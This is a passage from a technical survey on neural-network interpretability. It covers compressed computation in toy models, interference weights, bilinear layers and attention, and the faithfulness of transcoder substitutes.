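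The network receives 100 inputs, most of which are zero, and has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each. A fixed random embedding gives every input a direction in a residual stream of width 1,000, and the unembedding is the transpose of the embedding. One feed-forward layer with a skip connection and 50 ReLU neurons sits between them. The skip connection can supply xᵢ, so the 50 neurons have to compute 100 ReLU functions.

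One simple solution gives each of 50 functions its own neuron and ignores the other 50. If a nonzero input is a random number between −1 and 1, ignoring its ReLU causes an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that some neurons were helping to compute more than one function. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation". They suspected that it differed from computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparse inputs than they expected.

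Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) used the same network in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* to test an improved method. They expected to find one component for each of the 100 functions in the layer's input weights, each connected to many neurons. They were initially unsure whether to expect one component per function in the output weights or a single component for all of them, and a test network is less useful when the correct answer is unknown. They also tested a version of the 2022 model with an extra identity matrix in its hidden layer. The new method found the expected components in that model, but the older one from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* did not.

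Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation for the network's low error. They first presented the work at a workshop in 2025. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03. The skip connection therefore adds small amounts of the other inputs to each output, and the feed-forward layer can lower the error by cancelling them. Its effective target is

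ReLU(x) + Mx

where the off-diagonal entries of M are the overlaps with their signs reversed. If two inputs overlap by 0.1 and the second has the value 1, for example, 0.1 leaks into the first output, and the layer has to contribute −0.1.

Bhagat and colleagues trained the feed-forward layer directly on this target and varied M. With M set to zero and sparse inputs, the network didn't beat the simple solution. When they took a network trained with a nonzero M and continued training it without M, its error immediately returned to that of the simple solution. With a random M, the error fell as the typical size of M's entries grew to about 0.03, then rose as they grew larger. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that M affects most strongly.

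This is strong evidence that the advantage came from cancelling interference rather than from computing extra ReLU functions. The full mechanism remains unknown, because a network the researchers built by hand from M alone beat the simple solution but didn't match the trained one. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes from the dispute that comparing a network's loss with a baseline isn't enough without checking the mechanism.

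A change to the training objective does seem to produce computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the skip connection and the random embedding, so the 50 neurons had to compute 100 plain ReLU functions. On average, two inputs were nonzero at a time. Trained on the squared error, the network computed half the functions and ignored the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its fourth-power loss was about one twenty-eighth that of the simple solution of computing only half.

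The exponent matters because interference spreads small errors over many outputs. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, but their total fourth-power errors are 1 and 0.01, respectively. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave a similar solution.

They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each input has a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. An input's weights are around 0.34 on the neurons in its code and around −0.02 on the others. The output weights approximately reverse this coding. A version with three adjustable numbers (the two input weight values and the output scale) had a loss only 13% higher than the trained network's.

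None of these test networks is bilinear, and the successful solution depends on the ReLU. When one input is positive, the small negative weights keep the neurons outside its code below zero, so the ReLU sets them to zero. A bilinear layer can't turn a neuron off this way. The results show that a feed-forward layer can learn to share its neurons, but not how a bilinear layer would do so. Language models also aren't trained on a fourth-power loss, so it is unclear whether their usual training objective has the same effect.

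### Large weights with no useful function

When features are in superposition, so are the weights that connect them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) returns to the 2022 network to study this. The entries of the matrix WᵀW measure how strongly each feature affects each reconstructed feature. Ideally, the matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, but for the pentagon the off-diagonal entries are 0.31 and −0.81. These are interference weights, which exist only because five features share two dimensions.

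Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. One compares each weight with the value it would have if the network didn't have to compress its features. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it does not increase the loss. When they trained two networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starts, the useful weights were large in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two.

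In this network, ignoring small weights would remove most of the interference, so Olah and colleagues looked for a harder case. They found one with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where the network had to apply a sparse random matrix instead of copying its input. The useful weights and the interference weights then overlapped in size. They describe the note as very preliminary, and they didn't find a setup that kept all the properties they wanted when trained to convergence.

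In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same problem in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of width 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation or biases, so the direct path from the current token to the logits is the table UE. One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model has to complete with "E" after the token "IN". The largest weight from "IN" in the table is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

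Such a weight can arise partly because the table has about 16.8 million entries, while E and U together have only 2.1 million, so training can't set each entry independently. The weight does little damage because other contributions usually keep the probability of "utions" low. The model was still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some harmful weights, but it still couldn't have set every entry independently.

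Turner and colleagues also expanded the other paths. They replaced the feed-forward layer with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the layer using a larger number of sparse features, and calculated all the weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave about 331 million weights, which they scored in two ways:

| Measure | What it estimates | Result for "IN" to "utions" |
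|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How much the weight changes the output probabilities on real text | About 1,000 times lower than for the most effective weights from "IN" |
| Helpfulness | How much the loss rises when the weight is removed | Negative: removal improves the predictions |

A weight's size was a poor guide to whether it was useful. Some large weights were useful, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, but others were useless or harmful. Effectiveness was a better guide, because nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

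Filtering didn't make the model small enough to read. In a random sample, nearly half the weights were helpful on average, and a stricter count that excluded uncertain cases still classed tens of percent as helpful. For a transformer with 2.9 million parameters, this means tens of millions of helpful weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing better features would help more than improving the filter.

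### Interference in the interaction matrices

Bilinear layers let an analyst multiply weights through the network's nonlinearity, but this also multiplies the interference. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, and one hidden unit squares the input's component along p, the direction of one of those features. Every other feature has an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with p. When an analyst rewrites the unit's interaction matrix in terms of features, the weight of each pair is the product of the two features' overlaps with p.

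| Pair of features | Number of pairs | Size of each weight |
|---|---|---|
| The intended feature with itself | 1 | 1 |
| The intended feature with another | 999 | 0.1 |
| Any pair without the intended feature | 499,500 | 0.01 |

The intended weight is the largest, but it accounts for less than 1% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. If the model also has a useful interaction of size 0.05, 999 interference weights are larger. Sharkey's suggestion to start with the largest coefficients of the bilinear tensor could therefore lead an analyst to the wrong ones. Sparse features make this worse, because most pairs rarely or never occur together, so training does little to correct their weights.

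Tensor similarity also depends on these weights. A second network could square its reading of the same feature but have an unrelated embedding, so that the signs of its overlaps are independent of those in the first. When only one feature is present, both networks output 1 for the intended feature and 0.01 for any other. But with the features as inputs, their plain tensor similarity is only about 0.01, because the two functions differ when several features are present.

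In this example, eigenvectors leave the analyst with one pattern to interpret instead of half a million pairs, because the interaction matrix in the embedding space has only one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, p itself. But translating p back into features still produces 999 false entries of size 0.1 alongside the correct entry of 1. An interaction matrix of width d also has only d perpendicular eigenvectors, so if an answer depends on more than d features, some eigenvectors must mix several of them.

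Existing checks on the digit models offer some protection. The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, while the interference weights in Olah and colleagues' comparison were not. The deletion experiments showed that the top eigenvectors were enough to classify test images, which is close to a measurement of effectiveness. Neither check has been made on a bilinear model with thousands of sparse features in known directions. Another kind of decomposition wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, since Turner and colleagues expect similar interference when researchers split a network's parameters into components and multiply those through.

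The weights alone don't determine which connections are interference under the second definition. If "utions" often followed "IN" in another collection of text, the same table entry would be useful. Turner and colleagues needed about 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness, and up to a billion to estimate the helpfulness of a sample of weights. The weights are enough to describe what a bilinear model would do on any input, but identifying which of that behavior matters in practice requires data.

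An analyst may sometimes want to keep interference weights, because they are real connections and one hypothesis holds that they help to cause adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore these weights when studying whether a model is aligned with human intentions, but say that this needs serious scrutiny. A filter based on ordinary data could also hide a backdoor, as can adapting tensor similarity to such data.

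## From the small model to a language model

Unlike the toy model, a language model takes text rather than images as input, stacks many layers, uses attention to move information between positions, and rescales its vectors. In most current designs, each feed-forward layer also contains a Swish function, which the toy model lacks. Researchers have added these parts back in separate experiments. Some of them greatly increase the computation needed for the exact algebra, and others make the algebra impossible.

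### Real text

Unlike the image classifiers, a feed-forward layer in the middle of a language model has no labels for its inputs or outputs. Pearce and colleagues supplied them by training sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers in a six-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. They then rewrote the interaction matrices in terms of the autoencoders' features and looked for small groups of features with large weights.

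They describe one circuit in detail, an example they say they cherry-picked. It reverses the sentiment of the next word after a negation. Two output features of one layer point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. Both respond to words such as "not" and "never", but one makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next, while the other does the same for negative words such as "bad" and "hurt". If a story has made "bad" a likely next word, the first feature can make "good" more likely after "not".

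The largest weights for this output feature link negation features to features that predict negative words. Neither group has much weight when paired with itself, so the output feature needs both, like a logical AND. Its interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair that a product of two inputs would have.

To see how the eigenvectors produce an AND, suppose a feature that predicts negative words has an overlap of 1 with both eigenvectors, while a negation feature has overlaps of 1 and −1. Either feature alone contributes 0.62 − 0.66 = −0.04. Together, their overlaps add up to 2 and 0, so they contribute 0.62 × 4 = 2.48. (At one point the paper calls the first group of features positive, but the rest of its account requires features that predict negative words.)

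The two eigenvectors predict the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 for large activations. A correlation of 0.76 corresponds to about 58% of the variance, which leaves much of the feature's behaviour unexplained. Pearce and colleagues don't report testing whether removing the circuit makes the model's predictions after "not" worse.

They also tested whether simple structure of this kind is common. Besides the TinyStories model, they used two bilinear transformers with 162 million and 335 million parameters, each trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text. They took a layer about two thirds of the way through each model and approximated its output features with the top eigenvectors. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features.

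These correlations are measured only on inputs where the feature is active. They show that a few eigenvectors can predict how strongly a feature activates on those inputs, but not whether the eigenvectors can predict which inputs activate it. An approximation could have the same correlation and still give large values on many inputs where the feature is inactive.

The results also depend heavily on the autoencoder. For one layer of the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders for different lengths of time and approximated each feature with two eigenvectors.

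| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The transformer's weights were the same in all five cases, so the whole increase comes from the choice of features. The autoencoders reconstructed the layer's output about equally well, so an analyst couldn't have told from reconstruction error alone that the first dictionary was poor for reading the weights. Encouragingly, longer training led to features with simpler interactions.

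An earlier experiment, in *Weight-based Decomposition*, needed no dictionary for the outputs. It used a one-layer TinyStories model, in which the feed-forward layer's output goes straight to the unembedding, so words from the vocabulary, such as "swim", can serve as output directions. The paper describes its language results as preliminary.

Pearce and colleagues suggest that exact weights might still allow guarantees, because an analyst can bound what an approximation leaves out. Dropping every eigenvalue with magnitude below t changes the output by at most t times the squared length of the input. This bound can be loose. A normalised vector with 512 entries has a squared length of 512, so with t = 0.01 the output could in principle change by about 5.

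### Stacked layers

Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so a stack of n layers has degree up to 2ⁿ. The table shows the number of distinct coefficients in the polynomial for one output, including those of lower-degree terms, for layers with 128 inputs and 256 hidden units.

| Bilinear layers | Highest degree | Coefficients per output | Weights in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
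| 1 | 2 | 8,385 | 98,304 |
| 2 | 4 | 12.1 million | 196,608 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.35 trillion | 294,912 |

Fewer than 300,000 weights determine trillions of coefficients in the last row, so the coefficients can't vary independently. An analyst can therefore work with the layers' weights instead of writing out the polynomial.

Dooms and colleagues do this by treating each bilinear layer as a linear operation on two copies of its input. Unfolding a network with three such layers gives a tree with eight copies of the original input at the bottom. Branches at the same level share weights. A constant 1 appended to the input supplies the lower-degree terms, as with biases in the toy model.

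The algorithm starts at the input. It splits each layer into a part that preserves lengths and a remainder, then moves the remainder into the next layer, so that the earlier layers no longer differ in scale. It then works back from the output, calculates how much each internal direction contributes to the coefficients of the whole network, and removes the directions that contribute least. Because one removal affects every copy of a layer in the tree, small errors can add up. With three layers, the removals affect 15 places, and each can lose at most about 0.07% of its squared size if the total relative error is to stay below 10%.

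The researchers applied this to their three-layer classifier of street-number images, where removing about 90% of the internal dimensions reduced accuracy only slightly. In the first two layers, about 90% of the total weight, measured by squared weights or something similar, involved the constant input. Multiplying by a constant is a linear operation, so these layers mostly added up image patterns. Most of the multiplication happened in the third layer, which used about 13 input directions. The researchers could therefore trace that layer's main eigenvectors back to the pixels almost as they would in a one-layer model, and the resulting images looked like typical digits.

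The network may have been easy to read because it made little use of its depth. Dooms and colleagues give the accuracy of networks with different numbers of layers:

| Layers | Bilinear network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

Two extra bilinear layers raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, and the three-layer bilinear network was slightly less accurate than a one-layer ReLU network. The experiment shows that the algorithm can reveal when a deep network is nearly shallow, but not that the result would be readable for a network that needs high-degree terms. Dooms and colleagues expect complex interactions across several layers to be harder to interpret.

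Even in this model, the main features sometimes did not fully explain the output. For an image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect supported 9. The model still chose 3 because many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9. An analyst who kept only the largest feature would have predicted the wrong answer.

The computation grows linearly with the number of layers and with the fourth power of their width, while the memory grows with the cube of the width. A full three-way array contains about 17 million numbers at a width of 256 and about 69 billion at a width of 4,096. Depth is therefore much less of a problem for the algorithm than width, although it still makes the result harder for a person to understand.

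### Bilinear attention

In ordinary attention, each head scores every earlier position by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the earlier one. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total. Bilinear attention instead gets each weight by multiplying two such scores, so its weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

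Bilinear attention also makes it harder for a head to concentrate on one position. Suppose one relevant position has a score of 10 and 100 irrelevant positions have scores of 5. Softmax gives the relevant position about 60% of the weight. Bilinear attention multiplies two scores, so if both have these values, the relevant position gets a weight of 100 and each of the others gets 25. The relevant position then has less than 4% of the total. A head can avoid this by learning scores close to zero for irrelevant positions, but lowering a score doesn't shrink the weight as quickly as it does under an exponential. When the weight is spread out, more positions contribute to each output that an analyst studies.

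A second limitation is the rank of the attention pattern, the number of independent rows in the table of weights between positions. Before the causal mask blocks information from later positions, each table of scores has a rank of at most the head width. Multiplying two tables entry by entry raises this limit to the square of the head width. With softmax, the pattern can have as many independent rows as the text has tokens. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs accepts the lower expressiveness in exchange for less computation on long texts.

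Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a small language model with bilinear attention to test tensor similarity on text. It had two attention layers, eight heads per layer, about 2.9 million parameters and no feed-forward layers. They trained it on about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. The rank limit didn't matter in this model, because its 32-dimensional heads allow a rank of 1,024 and its texts were only 512 tokens long.

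One layer of bilinear attention has degree five, so two layers have degree up to 25. The researchers could still calculate the similarity between 101 training checkpoints. Tensor similarity divided training into several periods, while other measures mostly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's ability to predict common short sequences of tokens also kept changing through most of training.

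This is good evidence that the calculation works for a small language model, but weaker evidence that the periods are meaningful, because nobody knew in advance which changes should occur, unlike when the digit 9 disappeared from the street-number data. The model has no feed-forward layers, so it doesn't test the feed-forward path. A block with bilinear attention and a bilinear feed-forward layer has degree ten, so a stack of 12 would have degree up to a trillion.

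### Normalisation

Transformers usually normalise a vector before each layer by dividing it by its root-mean-square size. For a vector x with d entries, this is s = √(|x|²/d). A division by a square root isn't a polynomial operation, but a bilinear layer without biases removes the square root. If B is the layer's quadratic function, then

B(x/s) = B(x)/s² = d·B(x)/|x|²

The result is a ratio of two quadratic functions. The formula leaves out the learned scale factors and a small constant that prevents division by zero. Normalisation changes only the size of the layer's output, not its direction. Normalising the final vector before the unembedding is also fairly harmless, because it divides all the logits at a position by the same number and so can't change which is highest.

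However, normalisation makes unrelated features affect one another. Suppose a bilinear unit squares the strength of a feature, and the input contains only that feature, with strength 3. Leaving out the constant factor d, the unit's normalised output is 9/9 = 1. If the input also contains a perpendicular feature with strength 4, the output falls to 9/25 = 0.36, even though the unit squares only the first feature. Normalisation therefore removes the main advantage Sharkey claimed for bilinear layers, which was that their output is a sum of separate contributions from pairs of features.

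Normalisation is harder to handle in bilinear attention because the earlier position's vector appears three times, twice in the scores and once in the content that the head moves. Normalisation therefore divides by the cube of that vector's size, which leaves a square root in the formula. Riggs says that standard normalisation can still fit into the tensor framework, but that the separate normalisation of queries and keys in his 500-million-parameter models cannot. He regards this as a matter of degree, since it affects only a small part of the model.

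Researchers can also choose a form of normalisation that keeps the polynomial exact. Dooms and colleagues divided by an average size during training. Afterwards, that average became a single constant, which they merged into the neighbouring weights. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues divided the final vectors at all positions in their language model by the size of the vector at the first position. Because of the causal mask, that size depends only on the first token, so it can take at most 4,096 values, one for each token in the vocabulary. Both methods differ from the normalisation in current large language models, and neither study tests whether its method would work as well at that scale.

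### The Swish function

The gate in a SwiGLU layer is a more serious obstacle. The Swish function splits into two parts:

swish(z) = ½z + ½z·tanh(½z)

SwiGLU applies the Swish function to its gate input z, and Swish(z) = z/2 + (z/2)tanh(z/2). The first term gives half a bilinear layer, and the second is the error from treating SwiGLU as bilinear. At z = 0.2, the terms are 0.1 and about 0.01, so the error is small. At z = −5, tanh(z/2) is close to −1, so the terms are −2.5 and about 2.47. They almost cancel, which closes the gate. An analyst who ignored the second term would see a strong output where there is hardly any.

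No polynomial equals the second part. Its power series around zero converges only for z between −π and π, so adding more terms doesn't help outside that range. A different polynomial could approximate Swish closely over a wider but still limited range, but it would need a higher degree, and the degrees multiply from layer to layer.

### Converting trained layers

Even if bilinear models became easy to interpret, companies' current models use other components. One response is to approximate a trained layer without changing the model. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for the polynomial that approximates a standard or gated layer with the smallest average squared error when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution.

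A single ReLU neuron with no bias and a standard Gaussian input shows how this works. Its best quadratic approximation is roughly

0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z²

This approximation explains about 97% of the variance in the neuron's output, compared with 73% for the best linear approximation. It is less accurate for unusual inputs. At z = −3, for example, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.

Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. They used artificial images drawn from a Gaussian mixture that imitated the ten digits. Quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs throughout training. Midway through training, the linear approximation became much worse while the quadratic one hardly changed, which suggests that the network was learning to use pairs of pixels.

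The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a single ReLU neuron reaches 97% without any training. Much of the agreement may come from the shape of ReLU and the choice of inputs. The researchers also tested the linear approximation causally. They found the ten input directions it depends on and removed them from real test images. Removing the four most important reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to near chance, although people could still read the digits. This is strong evidence that the network relies on those directions, but it doesn't test the quadratic terms separately.

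Even for MNIST images, the method's exact calculation for the Gaussian mixture would need a table of about 95 billion numbers, so Belrose and Rigg started from the solution for independent Gaussian pixels and improved it by training on samples. They consider degree two the highest practical degree for the wide layers of large models, and say that their method can do little if the best quadratic approximation is poor. Earlier tests on Llama blocks suggest that it might be poor, since low-rank bilinear layers recovered little of what a linear map missed.

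Pearce and colleagues instead changed the model. They started with TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, already trained on 3 trillion tokens. Over another 120 million tokens of training, they gradually reduced β in the Swish function from 1 to 0, where SwiGLU becomes bilinear. They then trained the converted model on a further 280 million tokens. Its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that received the same extra training but kept its Swish functions.

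A difference of 0.05 means that the typical probability of the correct token was about 5% lower in relative terms. This is a small drop, given that the conversion used only about 0.013% as much text as the original training. The gap was still shrinking when the conversion ended, and Pearce and colleagues tried only one schedule, so a better one might reduce it further.

The converted model kept TinyLlama's attention and normalisation, so only its feed-forward layers became quadratic. There is also no evidence that the conversion preserved the original mechanisms. Because the gates can no longer close, the model has to learn other ways to cancel unwanted outputs. An analysis of the converted model would therefore describe only that model, and anyone who wanted to benefit from exact weights would have to deploy it instead of the original. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that developers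 would have little reason to do this if bilinear models performed worse.

### What a small model can establish

Researchers use toy models to support claims that need quite different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is possible | Four bilinear units per frequency can perform modular addition | Weights that carry it out |
| A method works where the answer is known | Eigenvectors recover the hidden target image | A test model with a known answer |
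| A language model uses a mechanism | A transformer multiplies sentiment and negation after "not" | Experiments on that transformer |

Claims about what a bilinear layer can compute carry over well to current feed-forward layers. Since swish(z) − swish(−z) = z, two SwiGLU units can reproduce one bilinear unit exactly. If the first unit uses the vectors l and r and the second uses −l and −r, their outputs add up to (l·x)(r·x). For example, if l·x = 2 and r·x = −3, the two units give about −5.28 and −0.72, which add up to −6. A SwiGLU layer of twice the width can therefore compute anything a bilinear layer can. This does not show whether training would find such a solution, particularly when the model could use the gate in a simpler way.

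A method that works on a toy model may still fail on a language model, because the toy model may lack whatever makes real models difficult. The eigenvector method recovered a single hidden image, but a language model may have thousands of features in superposition, with interference weights mixed in with the useful weights. Researchers can make toy tests more informative by adding one difficulty at a time while keeping the correct answer known. If a method fails as soon as features overlap, they know what to fix before trying it on a language model.

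Only the last kind of claim requires evidence from the real model. For the negation circuit, researchers could remove the two main eigenvectors from the layer and check whether predictions after "not" change as expected while other predictions stay the same. They could also activate the circuit in a sentence without negation and see whether the predicted sentiment reverses. Showing that a bilinear layer can compute the product, or even that the same circuit appears in many small models, can't replace these experiments.

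### The right outputs from the wrong mechanism

It might seem enough to build a simpler version of a layer and confirm that it gives the same outputs on a large collection of text. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example in which this fails. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input, using two ReLU neurons per input:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

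Olah trained transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for feed-forward layers, to imitate the original layer. With ordinary random inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly the layer's own neurons. He then repeated one input, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, in the training data. When this input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a special feature, absent from the original layer, that responded to the input and produced the whole answer at once.

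The penalty on active features favors the special feature because the transcoder needs only one active feature for the repeated input with it, instead of three without it. Olah found that the effect depends on the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty. The features for the three separate inputs also changed to stay inactive on the repeated one.

A simplified version with three inputs shows how this can go wrong. The inputs are never negative, so the original layer just copies them. Suppose the substitute has one feature, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), that adds its value to all three outputs. Each output also has its own feature, which subtracts the other two inputs from the corresponding input. For the first output, this feature is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

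| Input | Original layer | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If inputs like the last one are rare, the substitute will have a low average error. An analyst would then conclude that the layer recognises a special combination of three inputs, and would be wrong about its mechanism and its behaviour on new data.

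As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing how the outputs of the original layer and its substitute change when each input changes slightly. For each layer, these rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. In the simplified example, changing x₁ near (1, 1, 1) affects only the first output of the original layer but all three outputs of the substitute. When Olah penalised differences between the Jacobians during training, the special feature disappeared, although some of the others remained slightly distorted. He doesn't think a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly in a real model, because superposition adds small effects that are not worth reproducing. He describes the note as very preliminary.

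A transcoder can depart only so far from the original mechanism, since it replaces one layer at a time and has to match the result after each. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers, have more freedom. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a small logical model that they can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits and still match the model's behaviour. For instance, if A leads to B and B leads to C, the substitute might connect A directly to C.

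Bilinear layers partly solve this problem. If both the original layer and its substitute are bilinear, tensor similarity compares them on all inputs, so it also detects differences that appear only on uncommon inputs. Transcoders normally contain an activation function, so researchers would have to design the substitute differently. Even an architecture designed for interpretability doesn't guarantee correct explanations. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* examines transformers whose weights are mostly zero, which is meant to make their circuits readable. It presents evidence that the circuits researchers extract may not match the models' actual computations.

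### How much easier a bilinear transformer would be

Explaining a whole language model is harder, and no published work appears to have done it for even a small bilinear transformer with several layers. Riggs, who is trying to find circuits in such models, argues that they are easier to explain than ordinary ones because an analyst can combine their layers, read them from the weights and apply the results to every input. He doesn't claim that the algebra makes the task easy.

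He also points out that scaling the input doesn't change which parts of a bilinear layer matter, because every hidden unit's output grows by the same factor. This is less useful in a transformer, where the balance between the skip connection and the layer's output depends on the input's size. For example, if the model normalises the layer's input, doubling the vector before normalisation doubles what the skip connection carries but leaves the layer's output the same.

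A stronger example is steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If they add the vector v with strength α to the input x, a bilinear unit computes

(l·x + α l·v)(r·x + α r·v)

Suppose x gives 2 and 1 in the two dot products, and the steering vector v gives 1 and −1. At steering strength α, the output is (2 + α)(1 − α) = 2 − α − α², so it is 2 without steering, 0 at strength 1 and −4 at strength 2. The effect is a smooth quadratic function of the strength, whereas a ReLU neuron can switch on or off. As Riggs explains, the weights alone determine how the steering vector interacts with itself and with any other known direction. Its full effect also depends on the text, which determines which other directions are present. In a deep model, the change also passes through the later layers, where its effect becomes a polynomial of much higher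 degree.
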